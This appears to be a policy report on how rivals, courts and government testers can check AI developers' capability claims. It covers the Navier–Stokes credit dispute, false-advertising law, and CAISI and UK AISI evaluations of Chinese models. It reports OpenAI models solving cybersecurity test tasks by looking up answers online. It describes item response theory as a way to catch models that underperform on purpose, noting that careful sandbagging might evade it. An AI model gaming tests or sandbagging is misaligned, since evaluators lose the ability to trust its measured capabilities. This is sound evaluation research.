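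Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced closely related results with Alpöge, who would release the Riemann proof that November. The two had worked together privately for about a year, with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives the dates that each side reports:

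| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their key results | Buckmaster |
| August 22 | Lean verifies their first AI-written proof | Buckmaster |
| September 1 | OpenAI starts work after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems have been solved | OpenAI |
| September 3 | Buckmaster contacts an OpenAI mathematician, having heard that news of the work has reached the company | Buckmaster |
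| September 5 | OpenAI's agents reach their result | OpenAI |
| September 6 | Buckmaster talks with OpenAI researchers | Both |

Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a singularity can form under an external force in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI proved this for the Euler equations without a force, and for the Navier–Stokes equations with one. Since the theorems are different, the two sides' results could both be correct and new. The quarrel was over how OpenAI came to look for its theorem and how its staff behaved.

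Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from the pair's work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that rumors about Anthropic's models had prompted the effort, but said the two approaches appeared to be different. The dates do not settle the matter. OpenAI says it started two days before Buckmaster made contact, but he did so because news had already leaked. Even a bare rumor helps a company with 10,000 agents choose which problems to attack.

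Buckmaster, who had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, asked whether they could have influenced OpenAI's model, but did not accuse the company of anything. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. The pair's work could still have influenced the models through training. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI called this unlikely but said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use had helped improve its models. A few days later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the pair's last two months of Codex prompts could not have influenced the system. Those two months probably include the pair's main results, but not most of their year of work. OpenAI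 has not published the materials behind the investigation or the full logs of its agents, so outsiders cannot check its account.

The third dispute was about authorship. Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge worked at Anthropic, and had asked why Buckmaster would "ruin" his own career by going public. Bubeck denied trying to take away credit for Alpöge's own work and said Alpöge's job complicated authorship only of OpenAI's separate proof. He apologized for the career remark. Altman said Bubeck and the team had acted with integrity. These accounts of private conversations conflict, and no independent inquiry has published a finding on them.

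According to Quanta Magazine, both teams also relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had studied how external forces can make fluid equations break down. The two mathematicians received much less attention than their contribution deserved during the public argument between the two AI companies.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, signed a declaration on September 11 about the race between AI companies. They included Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska. The declaration accepted that AI may speed up real mathematical understanding, but objected that corporate competition rewards quick announcements over readable arguments, proper attribution and careful review. The Navier–Stokes episode supports at least their concern about speed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a verified proof on August 22 and spent the next two weeks trying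 to make it readable. OpenAI started and finished its own proof in those two weeks.

### A committee for Yang–Mills

OpenAI handled its next Millennium problem differently, by releasing a computer-checked proof on October 26. The proof establishes that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of the prize problem. The other half, called the mass gap, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November.

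Here experts must judge whether the formal statement matches the original question, because physicists used the theory for decades without an agreed mathematical definition. A committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

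The committee could make that second finding because its members knew the earlier work. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed it, since a proof can be valid even if the people whose ideas it uses are not named. Cryptographers formed a similar panel that month to judge what Anthropic's machine-checked results meant for encryption standards. Such a panel could probably resolve much of the Navier–Stokes dispute too, but it would need the agents' logs and the records of the Codex investigation, which only OpenAI can provide.

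## Can rivals, and the courts they sue in, be relied on to expose false claims?

IBM sold competing machines, so it had its own reasons to look for mistakes in Google's 2019 quantum claim, and it challenged the claim without needing to be asked. Officials might hope that rival AI companies will expose each other's exaggerations in the same way while the government listens to both. Economists have worked out when that is a safe way to learn the truth.

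### Learning from biased parties

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study a decision-maker who hears only from people with a stake in the decision. These people can hide evidence but can't forge it.

Suppose a government department is choosing between coding assistants from two firms, Alder and Birch. Everyone knows that Birch's assistant solves 68% of tasks. Alder's scored 80% on published tasks and 50% on new ones. A department that saw both results would average them to 65% and choose Birch. Alder publishes only the 80%. If the department relies on that figure alone, it will wrongly choose Alder, but Birch has a strong incentive to publish the 50%.

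If the department's estimate of Alder's assistant is too high, Birch gains by correcting it, and if it is too low, Alder does. The department doesn't need to be expert or suspicious, as long as the two firms want opposite things, the evidence can be checked, and each firm can get the evidence that would hurt the other.

A suspicious department could manage without Birch. If it knows that Alder ran both tests, it can assume that any result Alder withholds is the worst possible one, so Alder does better by publishing any result above that. Milgrom and Roberts find that a decision-maker this shrewd and well informed may not need competition.

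But the department may not know whether Alder ran the second test. Say it thinks there is an even chance that Alder did, and that the result is equally likely to be 80% or 50%. Alder publishes an 80% and hides a 50%. It is therefore silent in three quarters of cases: half the time because it ran no test, and a quarter of the time because it is hiding a bad result. Given silence, the chance that the assistant's true score on new tasks is 50% is

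$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{4}}{\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

and the department's best estimate of that score is 60%. Averaged with the published 80%, this gives 70%, so the department chooses Alder. Alder has gained by hiding its result even though the department reasoned perfectly well.

Rivalry also affects how hard people look for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares a single investigator with two people who each argue for one side. Suppose the investigator earns a bonus only if the evidence changes the decision. After finding good evidence for one side, the investigator has no reason to look for equally good evidence for the other, because the two would cancel out. Two advocates keep looking if each is paid when their own side wins. Each may also hide what they find, so the method still depends on the opponent having access to the same evidence.

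### Where this fails for AI developers

AI developers often lack the access they need to check a rival's claims. For example, outsiders could not check o3's FrontierMath score until OpenAI released the model. Rivals can't test a model at all if the lab keeps it for internal use.

Terms of service may prevent a company from testing a rival's product even when it is on sale. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search engine for doctors, sued three competitors. It accused one of them, Veracity Health, of breaking its terms of service to gain access to the product and extract information from it. The two companies settled that autumn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). A company that broke a rival's terms to test its product could face a similar suit, although Veracity was accused of extracting information rather than checking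 a claim.

Rivals may also want to hide the same information. Suppose the department plans to split $100 million evenly between Alder and Birch, and Birch discovers that the test both firms advertise is far too easy. Publishing this would raise Birch's share to 55% but shrink the budget to $80 million. Birch would receive $44 million instead of $50 million, so it keeps quiet.

A company gains little by publicizing a flaw that its own product shares, and medical AI tools have such a flaw. In July 2026, researchers from Stanford, Harvard and a network called ARISE ran 1,100 real clinical cases through several of these tools, and the one made by Doximity, a competitor of OpenEvidence, came first. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) quotes OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objecting that a rigorous study would not allow re-tests. It was reasonable to ask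 about re-tests, but 76.6% of the harmful errors across all the systems were omissions, where the AI left out something important.

Developers could also share an interest in understating what AI can do. A law might require costly safeguards for any model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A lab that found a way to draw this ability out of a rival's model might then find that the method worked on its own model too, so exposing the rival could bring the same costs on itself. I know of no proof that any lab has stayed silent for this reason, but officials should not assume that a rival would speak up.

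The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica reach a more encouraging conclusion. In their model, making the parties' interests less aligned, or stopping them from colluding, never reduces the information revealed. But the model assumes that each party can produce whatever evidence it chooses, and a lab can't do that if it can't run its rival's system.

### Science courts and agreed tests

Arthur Kantrowitz, who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed a "science court" in which opposing experts would argue and question one another in front of officials and a panel of scientists from neighboring fields. The panel would rule on disputed facts and make no policy recommendations.

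Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978) describes how the US Department of Energy used a procedure similar to a science court in spring 1977 to evaluate eleven alternative approaches to nuclear fusion. Advocates defended each approach, critics looked for weaknesses, and a panel scored the physics, the technology and the desirability of the reactor. James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, was generally pleased. Some critics didn't take the job seriously enough, but others changed sides when they saw convincing evidence, which a lawyer representing a client could hardly do.

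That March, Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court to consider whether a high-voltage power line across farmland threatened people's health. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether the line was needed, and wanted the governor to be the judge. Perpich refused, and the court never met. Kantrowitz said this was because the governor, unlike the Department of Energy, had no power to impose the procedure. The farmers also had a point, because a ruling on health would not have addressed their main complaint, the loss of their land without their consent. A science court on whether GPT-6 Astra counts as artificial general intelligence would probably have the same problem.

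Adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, needs no judge. Opponents agree before an experiment on how to run it and which results would count against each side's position. Supporters of two theories of consciousness did this in a study of 256 people, published in 2025. Some of each theory's predictions failed, but neither side abandoned its theory.

Two AI labs could agree on the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts and the size of gap that would count as a lead, then let an outsider run both models. If DeepMind had arranged its AlphaZero rerun this way, Stockfish's developers would have set up Stockfish themselves. The weakness is that both sides have to agree, and a company whose claim has already made headlines has little reason to risk a test that might contradict it.

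### Suing over an advertisement

A judge, unlike Perpich, can compel a company to disclose evidence. Once a lawsuit gets past its early stages, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, so a rival might see the test records behind a claim.

In the United States, a competitor would normally sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising. According to the law firm Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), the competitor must prove that the advertisement contains a false or misleading statement of fact that tends to deceive a substantial part of its audience, matters to buyers and is likely to harm the competitor. A court can award damages or the advertiser's profits, and order the advertiser to stop even before trial.

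If a statement is literally false, such as a made-up benchmark score, the court can presume that it deceived people. If each figure is true but the comparison misleads, the competitor usually needs a customer survey or similar evidence that it deceived people. This would apply to a comparison that used a different harness for each model, like OpenAI's on ARC-AGI-3.

The words "tests show" in an advertisement change what a rival must prove. If the advertisement says only that one model is better than another, the rival has to prove that it isn't. If the advertisement adds that tests show this, the rival can win by proving that the tests don't support the conclusion, even if nobody knows which model is better.

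Relying on rivals and courts to expose false claims is still difficult. *Bayer can't enjoin J&J's cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes* (2026), a blog post by law professor Rebecca Tushnet, describes a case from April 2026. Johnson & Johnson had announced a 51% lower risk of death for patients on its prostate cancer drug than for those on Bayer's, based on a study of medical records rather than a randomized trial. Bayer argued that doctors had given its drug to sicker patients, but had no data to show it. Johnson & Johnson's expert calculated that a hidden difference could explain the result only if it made patients 350% more likely to receive Bayer's drug and 350% more likely to die. Bayer also criticized a data source and a way of reporting survival that it had used in its own research. The judge refused to stop the advertising.

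An AI developer that sued over a rival's harness would face similar problems. It would have to rerun the test and show how much the harness changed the score, and its case would look weak if its own launch tables used the same methods. Disclosure would also help the defendant. Johnson & Johnson had described the study's limits to an audience of doctors, and a footnote about a harness might likewise be enough for engineers, though perhaps not for the general public.

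A competitor can also complain to the National Advertising Division, which the advertising industry set up to police itself. The advertiser then has to show that it had good evidence for its claim. In 2025 the division reviewed Microsoft's advertising for its AI assistant Copilot. Microsoft had relied on a survey in which users said they were more productive, but the division concluded that the survey did not show that their productivity had risen. The division usually decides within months, but compliance is voluntary. If a company refuses to comply, the division can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

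### Papers, posts and claims to be first

Courts are reluctant to judge research. The federal appeals court that covers New York has ruled that a company can't sue for false advertising over conclusions drawn from non-fraudulent data, if the authors described the data and methods accurately and scientists genuinely disagree about the subject. The court also protected a press release about the research. The judge in Bayer's case left open how far this protection extends to a company's own announcements.

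*Elsevier's "peer review" claims are commercial advertising, but not shown false*, another of Tushnet's posts, shows how little such a lawsuit may resolve. Global Plasma Solutions, which sells air purifiers, sued the publisher Elsevier in 2022 over a journal article reporting that one of the company's devices increased the levels of some chemicals in the air. The researchers had averaged two very different test results without telling readers. The judge found this "concerning", but ruled for Elsevier in October 2026 because there was no evidence that the publisher had known of a problem. The court did not have to decide whether the article's findings were right.

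A report on a company's own website gets less protection. DoubleVerify, which checks that online advertisements reach real people, sued its competitor Adalytics over a report suggesting that DoubleVerify's customers were paying to show advertisements to bots. In April 2026 a judge in Maryland let most of the case proceed (Tushnet, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, 2026). Adalytics had not published in a scientific journal, and it said on its website that it released such work partly to "attract new clientele". It had warned readers against drawing conclusions about blame, but this did not get the case dismissed. The judge had not yet weighed the evidence, so the ruling does not show that the report was wrong.

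A lab's post about a rival's benchmark scores would look much like the Adalytics report, so the Lanham Act probably applies to it, though it doesn't apply to most research papers. But a company can also sue under the Act over a competitor's accurate criticism, and the competitor may spend a year or more defending that criticism. Exposing a rival's false claim is therefore riskier than it is in the economists' models.

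It is harder to sue successfully over criticism published by someone other than a competitor. The Chinese chip maker YMTC sued its American rival Micron over a blog and a report that Micron had allegedly helped to fund. That August, the court ruled that neither was commercial speech, partly because of their political content (*anti-Chinese memory chips blog & report weren't commercial speech*, 2026). A company might therefore avoid liability for a misleading attack on a Chinese AI model if others publish it as a warning about national security.

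Rivals mostly can't use false advertising suits to challenge claims to be first, either. Igloo advertised the world's first cooler made entirely from biodegradable materials, although Vericool said it had sold one earlier. In May 2026 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against Vericool, with one judge dissenting. Judge Nelson (2026), in *Vericool World, LLC v. Igloo Products Corp*, held that being first to market is not a characteristic of the product itself. That March, another federal appeals court had rejected a similar complaint about who was the first African American-owned company to distill bourbon. *CA6 interprets literal falsity narrowly but says materiality implements the standing requirement* (2026) explains that the disputed statements were not unambiguously false, because one company had opened its own distillery and the other had used somebody else's. A false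 advertising suit between OpenAI and Anthropic over which of them first proved a theorem would probably fail too.

### What regulators and investors have challenged

The FTC can act against a company that had no good evidence for a claim, even if no competitor was injured. Its clearest case on AI performance concerns Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed over 98% accuracy, but the model behind the tool was trained to classify academic writing and was right about 53% of the time on other AI-generated text. The FTC did not say there who ran the test or how many texts it included.

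Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0. The law firm FKKS dates the approval to August 28, 2025, four months after the complaint. Workado must have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim, keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC. The proposed order also required it to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, a rule that would be useful for every AI launch post.

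Troutman counts 13 FTC actions over exaggerated AI claims. Investors and customers have brought other cases, and so has the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors:

| Company | Claim | Finding or allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector was over 98% accurate | About 53% on non-academic text, according to the FTC | Order in 2025, with no payment among its listed terms |
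| Apple | New iPhones would have certain AI features | Customers alleged that the features were limited or missing | Proposed $250 million settlement in 2026 |
| Delphia and Global Predictions | They used AI to guide investments | The SEC found that they had not used it as they claimed | $400,000 in combined penalties in 2024 |
| Presto Automation | Its AI took restaurant orders without human help | The SEC found that most orders needed a person | Order without a penalty in 2025 |
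| Nate | Its shopping app completed purchases with AI | Prosecutors alleged that human workers did nearly all of it | Founder charged in 2025 |

In these cases the product was missing, late or far worse than advertised. No one had to decide whether a 4-point lead was real or which test harness was fair. Regulators can establish that a company had no basis for claiming 98%, but they have shown no interest in ranking frontier models. Securities law has unusually wide reach because it covers statements to private investors as well as advertisements, so a false benchmark score in a fundraising presentation could cause more legal trouble than the same score in a research paper.

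### Lawsuits between AI companies

None of these cases is between two frontier developers. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, but over trade secrets rather than a capability claim. The closest example is the dispute between OpenEvidence and Doximity. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) records that OpenEvidence accused its rival in June 2025 of trying to get its source code. Doximity then sued too, alleging that OpenEvidence promoted itself with false claims, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other in spat over medical AI*. By November the dispute also included accusations of harassment and defamation. An independent test that ranked both products came out the following July, and doctors could learn more about the products from it than from the published court filings.

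Courts are also slow. Vericool sued in 2022 and lost its appeal in 2026. Two probiotics companies in a dispute that began in 2019 were still arguing in July 2026 over what their clinical studies showed (Tushnet, 2026, *Probiotic throwdown continues w/factual dispute over clinical studies*). By the time a court ruled on a claim about a frontier model, the model would probably be several generations old.

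Courts rule much faster on requests to stop an advertisement before trial. Bayer filed its case in 2026 and had a ruling by April 17, but it lost because it offered objections instead of data. To win such a request, a developer needs its own test results, which it can publish as soon as it has them.

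## What can government testers establish?

A government that doesn't want to depend on rivals or wait for courts can test a model itself. In the United States, this job belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

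Both sides may have reported their scores accurately. They used different tests, and CAISI's included some that DeepSeek is unlikely to have seen.

### Nine tests of DeepSeek V4

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. These are the results for V4 and two American models:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
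| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
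| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. The test requires models to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although a few outside parties may have seen them.

V4's deficit comes almost entirely from three tests. It trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the two held-out tests and the cybersecurity challenges, but by only 4 points on average on the other six. It beats Opus 4.6 on four of those six. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to well-known public tests, but the mathematics tests would show little difference anyway because all three models score above 90% on them.

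CAISI gave every model the same agent program and the same limit on how much text it could read and write. It ran V4 on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also committed to the benchmarks in advance. One score in the table is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the cybersecurity challenges and calculated its results on the rest.

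### Item response theory

To combine the results, CAISI uses item response theory, a method developed for comparing students who sit exams with questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *b*. The chance that the model solves the task is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The number *a* sets how sharply a task separates stronger models from weaker ones. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which *a* is 1 for every task. A program then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Each domain gets equal weight, as does each benchmark within a domain.

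CAISI reports ability on an Elo-like scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 has 800. The gap of 460 points equals 2.65 in the formula's units. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, then *b* equals V4's ability, and GPT-5.5's chance is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.65}} \approx 93\%$$

On easier and harder tasks, the same gap in ability looks quite different:

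| Task | V4's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Hard | 10% | 61% |

Two models can look almost equal on a test of easy tasks even if one is far stronger. Tasks that nearly every model solves have little effect on CAISI's estimates of ability.

### From points to months

To turn points into months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It draws separate trend lines for American and Chinese models, using only those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The lag is how long after the American line the Chinese line reaches a given level. For V4, the nearest American match was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

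If GPT-5 also has about 800 points, and GPT-5.5 represents the American frontier in April 2026, American models gained 460 points in eight months, or about 58 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 is 28 points, or about half a month of progress at that rate. But this margin does not cover the choice of benchmarks, which matters much more. V4 appeared to lag the American frontier by two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and by eight months on those CAISI chose.

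The next report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), shows how sensitive the conversion is. CAISI matched GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. On the eight benchmarks used for both GLM-5.2 and V4, GLM-5.2's scores ranged from 2 points lower than V4's to 7 points higher. Yet CAISI matched the two models to American ones released four months apart.

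Part of the difference may come from a change in the tests. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 did badly, and added a second cybersecurity benchmark. On cybersecurity alone, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, which was released only four months before GLM-5.2. "Eight months" is therefore a reasonable summary of one set of tests, but officials shouldn't treat it as a precise measurement of how far behind China is.

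### Three objections

In a thread titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter gave an uncharitable reading of the V4 result, saying that the US government had found that American models did best on tests only it could run. The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

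The comment overstates how much of the evidence is private. It counts the cybersecurity challenges as private, but CAISI's July report calls them public, and ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a foundation. PortBench is the only one of the nine tests that CAISI alone controls, and V4 would still trail badly on the other two tests without it. But outsiders can't check PortBench for mistakes, and as of May CAISI had not yet published its planned full description.

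CAISI could answer much of this objection without revealing the tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing each model's result on each test item. If CAISI did this for PortBench, identifying tasks only by number, critics could recalculate the models' abilities using different weights and check whether the lag remained.

The same paper also points out that giving each model a single ability score makes sense only if one underlying ability explains most of its results. V4 is slightly better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics but much worse at cybersecurity, and a single score hides that difference. Even one benchmark can mix abilities. WildJailbreak, a safety test, contains both harmful and harmless requests. Ai2, an American research institute, found that results on the harmful requests mostly reflect safety, while results on the harmless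 ones are more closely related to general reasoning.

CAISI says it chose the single-ability version because it is simple and predicts results well. It also publishes the separate scores, and in its July report it fitted a separate scale for cybersecurity. Someone planning the defense of a power grid should use that scale instead of the overall one.

The hardest objection to answer is that a government is judging a foreign rival. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. Its work also has political uses. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, praises CAISI for publishing research on DeepSeek's security flaws so that businesses can "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". When CAISI (2025) evaluated an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it also found that the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time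 in Chinese and 7% in English. A government may reasonably want to know this, but it is not a measure of capability.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This figure doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's eight-month estimate, since V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of only 4 points on six of CAISI's own tests.

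There is some evidence that CAISI tests fairly. It reported that V4 was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. NIST also published CAISI's finding that two OpenAI models had solved cybersecurity tasks by looking up the answers online, GPT-5 on three tasks and o3 on one. CAISI did not find any of the Chinese models it tested doing this. It also isn't clear which way a biased tester would lean, because a long Chinese lag suggests that export controls are working and a short one suggests that they need tightening.

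### GLM-5.2 and its developer's claims

In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI sets its own results beside the claims of the developer, Z.ai:

| Subject | What Z.ai claimed | What CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, compared with other open models | The strongest on standard tests | Probably true |
| Coding, compared with Anthropic's models | Roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6 |
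| Cyberattack skills | No results | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions | No results | No publicly available attack succeeded |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | No results | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into attacks |

GLM-5.2's 19-point gap to Opus 4.8 on PortBench is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. GLM-5.2 also trailed on the public SWE-Bench Verified, scoring 75% to Opus 4.8's 87%. Z.ai's own scores may still be accurate, because Z.ai was describing other tests and a comparison at similar levels of token use. But a customer who read its claim as a general description of the model's coding ability would have expected too much.

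The last three rows are probably the most useful to a government, because Z.ai had published nothing on those subjects. A rival might have tested them too, but it would have had to publicize the areas where GLM-5.2 did well.

CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. The public can't use those versions, so the results compare the underlying models' capabilities, which security planners need to know, rather than the products customers can buy. CAISI also warns that tests of the online services that host the Chinese models might give different results.

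### Kimi K3 in a week

The table Moonshot AI published at Kimi K3's launch did not cover cybersecurity. On July 23, 2026, a week after the model's release and before its weights were due to become public, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome and gives higher scores for more powerful attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% two weeks earlier, so even one tester's results can shift by a few points. The strongest models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 never did. This shows that Kimi K3 is much weaker at this, but it can't rule out an occasional success, because a model that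 succeeded 7% of the time would still fail all 41 tasks about one time in 20.

The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It has 32 steps:

| | Average step reached | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |

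The simulated network has no defenders, and the test does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once someone has given it access to the network. The test may understate what a patient attacker could do because it limits computing, and UK AISI has found that models get further in such simulations with more of it.

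The testers worked quickly, but their test was narrower as a result. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their evaluations, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The results still gave officials a useful warning four days before anyone could download the model. The joint test also gave British officials findings that their own experts had helped produce. Those findings are less likely to persuade Beijing, because Britain is an American ally.

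### What Britain and the EU can demand

The UK set up its institute without legal power to make companies hand over their models. The institute needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased or closed model in depth, but it can download an open model without permission.

A developer that cooperates could still supply a model that deliberately underperforms, or later switch its online service to a different model. Item response theory can help detect both. A model that fails easy questions while solving hard ones does not fit the expected pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), partly written by UK AISI researchers, fitted such patterns to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The method could detect simple forms of deliberate underperformance and changes to the model behind an online service, though a model that chose its mistakes more carefully might still escape notice.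 About ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks, so repeating the check would take little effort.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office legal powers to test general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92, the office can request documents from a model's developer. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk that could affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access, including to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to impose these fines was due to start in August 2026.

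The AI Office can use these powers to check whether a developer is complying with the law and to investigate such risks. It couldn't demand two companies' models merely to compare their mathematical ability. The Act's reporting requirements for developers also have gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the law defines a "serious incident" for complete AI systems but not for the models inside them.

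Germany is also building its own institute. The National Security Council's decision to create it seems to focus on cybersecurity, but a German official has since suggested a broader role, according to LawAI.

### Thirty days before release

The US government can see some models before the public does. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework with these terms:

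- A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of cyber capabilities.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The White House cleared a full launch in July after technical testing, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest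 model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The center is critical of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion in June. Both are persuasive about how much pressure companies faced. The framework may also cover too little. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers could decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that 30 days might not be long enough to find the dangers. Fear of retaliation may lead a company to submit its model, but it doesn't guarantee that every dangerous model gets tested.

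The administration finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it. A month later, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner wrote in Lawfare that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does prevent this, UK AISI could lose early access to American models.

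Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking skills could help both hackers and developers who want to pass it. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long included exact public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The government could publish what triggers a review, how many models it has reviewed, and how long each review took and its outcome. It could also explain how it chose the about 100 organizations that have early access to models.

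CAISI has lost influence over the same period. The order gives the leading role to the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA, while NIST is only consulted. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. CAISI still published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July. Its director resigned that month after three months in the job, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026).

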